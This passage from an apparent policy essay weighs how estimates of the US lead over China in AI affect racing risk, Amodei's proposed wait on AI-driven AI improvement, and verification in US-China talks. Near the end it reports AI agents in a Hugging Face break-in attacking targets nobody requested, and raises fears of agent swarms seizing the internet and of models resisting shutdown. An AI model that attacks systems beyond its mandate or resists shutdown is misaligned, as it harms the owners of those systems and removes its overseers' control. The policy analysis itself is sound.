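A calculation like Armstrong and colleagues' shows why. Take two evenly matched teams with maximum enmity, and suppose that giving up one percentage point of safety buys d points of extra chance of winning. The teams settle at

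s = 1 / (2d),

again with a maximum of 1. If a point of safety buys half a point of winning chance, both teams stay completely safe. If it buys two points, both end up at 25%. So a government that publishes a close gap does much less harm if being slightly ahead is worth little.

### Do the United States and China fit the model?

Knowing the size of the lead makes a race safer in some ways. Both countries know roughly how good their own models are, both fear the other's victory, and a developer can save time by testing less. But at maximum enmity, American officials would consider a safe Chinese success as bad as a disaster that also hits the United States, which would be an extreme view even in Washington.

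The model of a single race with one winner fits the present less well. As Bauschard points out, an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. If the lead keeps switching between companies, a small lead can't be decisive. The single-race model would fit better during the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner predicts, which could make a lead of a few weeks permanent.

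In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real AI system such as GLM-5.3 can help attackers even if it trails the leaders. The model's teams become more cautious when they correctly believe the race is uneven, but that belief gives no protection against a trailing system.

The teams also have fixed capabilities, while Chinese developers learn from American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect slower American development to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to distill or steal (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In that case the United States could slow down by more than its lead without being overtaken.

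The most important difference between the model and the real race is that the model's teams start with no idea who is ahead, while American and Chinese officials already think the United States leads by some months. A new estimate can calm them if it shows a larger gap than they thought, or alarm them if it shows a smaller one. The average over all possible gaps is of little use for predicting which will happen.

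Both sides must also believe the estimate. Suppose the American capability is 1.1 above the Chinese one, enough for the United States to win while being completely safe, but Chinese leaders think the gap is only 0.3. They may cut their safety below 70% because they expect that to win them the race. They will lose, but in the real world their unsafe system could still cause harm. An accurate but secret American estimate wouldn't prevent this, and a public one might not either if Chinese leaders take it for propaganda. The Commerce Secretary's boasts about CAISI's results make that reaction more likely.

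Hostility also affects how a country acts when it knows it is behind, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states use technologies before learning to make them safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the trailing state isn't very capable, it won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the trailing state is capable and very hostile, it may take the risk while still behind. The same eight-month lead could therefore be safe when relations are good but dangerous in a crisis.

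### Could the lead pay for Amodei's waiting period?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for companies at the AI frontier. One of its five principles is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment.

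The American lead seems long enough for a single wait. Raschka's newest estimate of the lead was 93 days, just over the longest initial wait, and CAISI's was about eight months. But companies would have to wait again after each large advance. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. Six of Amodei's longer waits would take 360 to 540 days, longer than the American lead on any current estimate.

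Häggström's calculation gives an upper limit because it assumes that nothing improves during the wait, although developers could keep working with their older models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives more realistic figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with large uncertainty.

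The table subtracts those delays from four estimates of the lead, assuming that China doesn't slow down at all.

| Estimated lead | After a 2-month delay | After a delay of 3.5 to 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 1 month ahead | 0.5 to 2 months behind |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 2 months ahead | Between 0.5 months ahead and 1 month behind |
| 6 months (Epoch AI's stricter rule) | 4 months ahead | 1 to 2.5 months ahead |
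| 8 months (CAISI) | 6 months ahead | 3 to 4.5 months ahead |

Whether the United States would still be ahead when AI can do most office work depends on which estimate is right. Even for a single model such as Kimi K3, the estimates differ by more than the length of the wait. Current measurements therefore support trying the wait once, but they aren't enough to show that the United States could keep the rule until AI automates research and stay ahead.

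The United States would lose less of its lead if China slowed down too. If China's delay is 40% as long as America's, a five-month American delay shortens the lead by only three months. Nobody has measured the real percentage, and the disagreement over distillation suggests it could be much lower.

#### Does Amodei connect the wait to the lead?

The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes in his November essay are only loosely tied to the size of the American lead. In September he made the lead a ceiling on any slowdown, but the passage proposing 60 to 90 days doesn't mention China or any estimate of the lag. His concern there is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Elsewhere in the essay, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers the worry about China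 by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

That is probably true of one wait, but Amodei's case would be stronger if he said how much of the lead he expected the rule to use up. His proposed agency could consider the size of the lead when deciding whether to lengthen the wait. It would need an estimate of the lag in AI research ability in particular, because a model's score in science or hacking may not show how much it would speed up its developer's work.

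Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If he is right about how long the work will take, the lead could provide time for only a small part of it, however accurately anyone measured the lead.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues almost the opposite, that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. On this view, officials should count chips instead of measuring the lag in months.

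Computing power seems a more secure advantage than a lead in released models, since a thief can copy an algorithm but not a data center. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also calls it the most important ingredient in frontier models. But American companies don't share their computing power. If four companies each had a quarter of the American total and China pooled all of its computing power, each company would have only 2.25 times as much as China. Parrack discusses this objection too.

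Competition among American companies is a problem for any plan to use the lead over China to slow down. Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. A company that is eight months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its American competitors, so it can't safely give up eight months by itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when all capabilities are public. A better estimate of China's progress wouldn't solve this problem, but Amodei's law would help by making every American company wait.

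### Could measurement help the talks with China?

In September 2026, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the hotline in his November essay. Shared measurement could help both the dialogue and the hotline, but the two governments would first have to decide what to measure.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to take more precautions than each would take alone. In their model, such an agreement depends on knowing the other side's safety level, which is different from knowing its capability. If the close pair from before, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, has half the enmity (0.5) and both teams know the gap, the leader chooses 60% safety. The leader can then expect a value of 0.6 and its rival 0.3.

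If both teams promised complete safety and kept the promise, the leader would still win, and the values would rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the trailing team. But the trailing team could break its promise, cut its safety to just under 70%, and win, raising its expected value to almost 0.7. The leader knows this, so even if it knew the gap more exactly, it wouldn't trust the promise unless it could check its rival's precautions.

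This is a reason to exchange evidence about safeguards, monitoring and pre-release tests rather than publish a joint ranking. In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. China would have to accept similar evaluators, and each government would have to believe what the other's evaluators reported. Neither will be easy while each side suspects the other of spying.

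The hotline could be more useful if the United States and China agreed in advance on even a few tests of hacking ability and resistance to shutdown. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was seeing an accident or an attack. An American official could describe the model by its results on the agreed tests, and Chinese engineers who had run the same tests on their own models would know what it could do.

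Each side could report only whether a model had passed an agreed level of danger, which would reveal little about who was ahead. The tests would have to leave out anything that taught an attacker something new, and a government could still lie about its results. Sharing results also wouldn't remove every misunderstanding. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that military planners, intelligence analysts and scientists understand uncertainty differently even within one government, and that one side's sensible hedging can look like aggression to the other.

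Negotiators may also need to know the gap. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal when the United States is clearly going to win, but by then the gap might be too large for such a pact.

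Chinese leaders may also reject an agreement that makes the gap permanent. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*) argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling trade to encourage a mutual deal. In his September essay, Amodei asked the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and Beijing called his plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). So Chinese officials may well see an American proposal to measure the gap together as a way to check that the chip controls are working.

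### Do published figures feed the race?

Businesses and politicians can use any figure for the lead to demand more speed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation. Those policies differ so much that the companies can hardly have derived them all from one measurement. A very large American lead creates another danger, because Chinese leaders might see what Bauschard calls a closing window and act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became lasting.

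These are good reasons for CAISI to be careful about what it puts in a headline. A lead given as a single number of months is easy to turn into a slogan. CAISI could better address Bauschard's question, "Lead in what?", by publishing separate estimates for hacking, AI research and other important abilities, each with a realistic range. Officials would still quote whichever number suited them, but others could check it against the rest.

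Stopping publication would probably make matters worse. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and the developers themselves would still publish scores, and politicians would still quote them. Many of those scores come from public benchmarks, on which Chinese models look closest to American ones. Both governments might then think the race was closer than it is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the greatest risks when the race is close.
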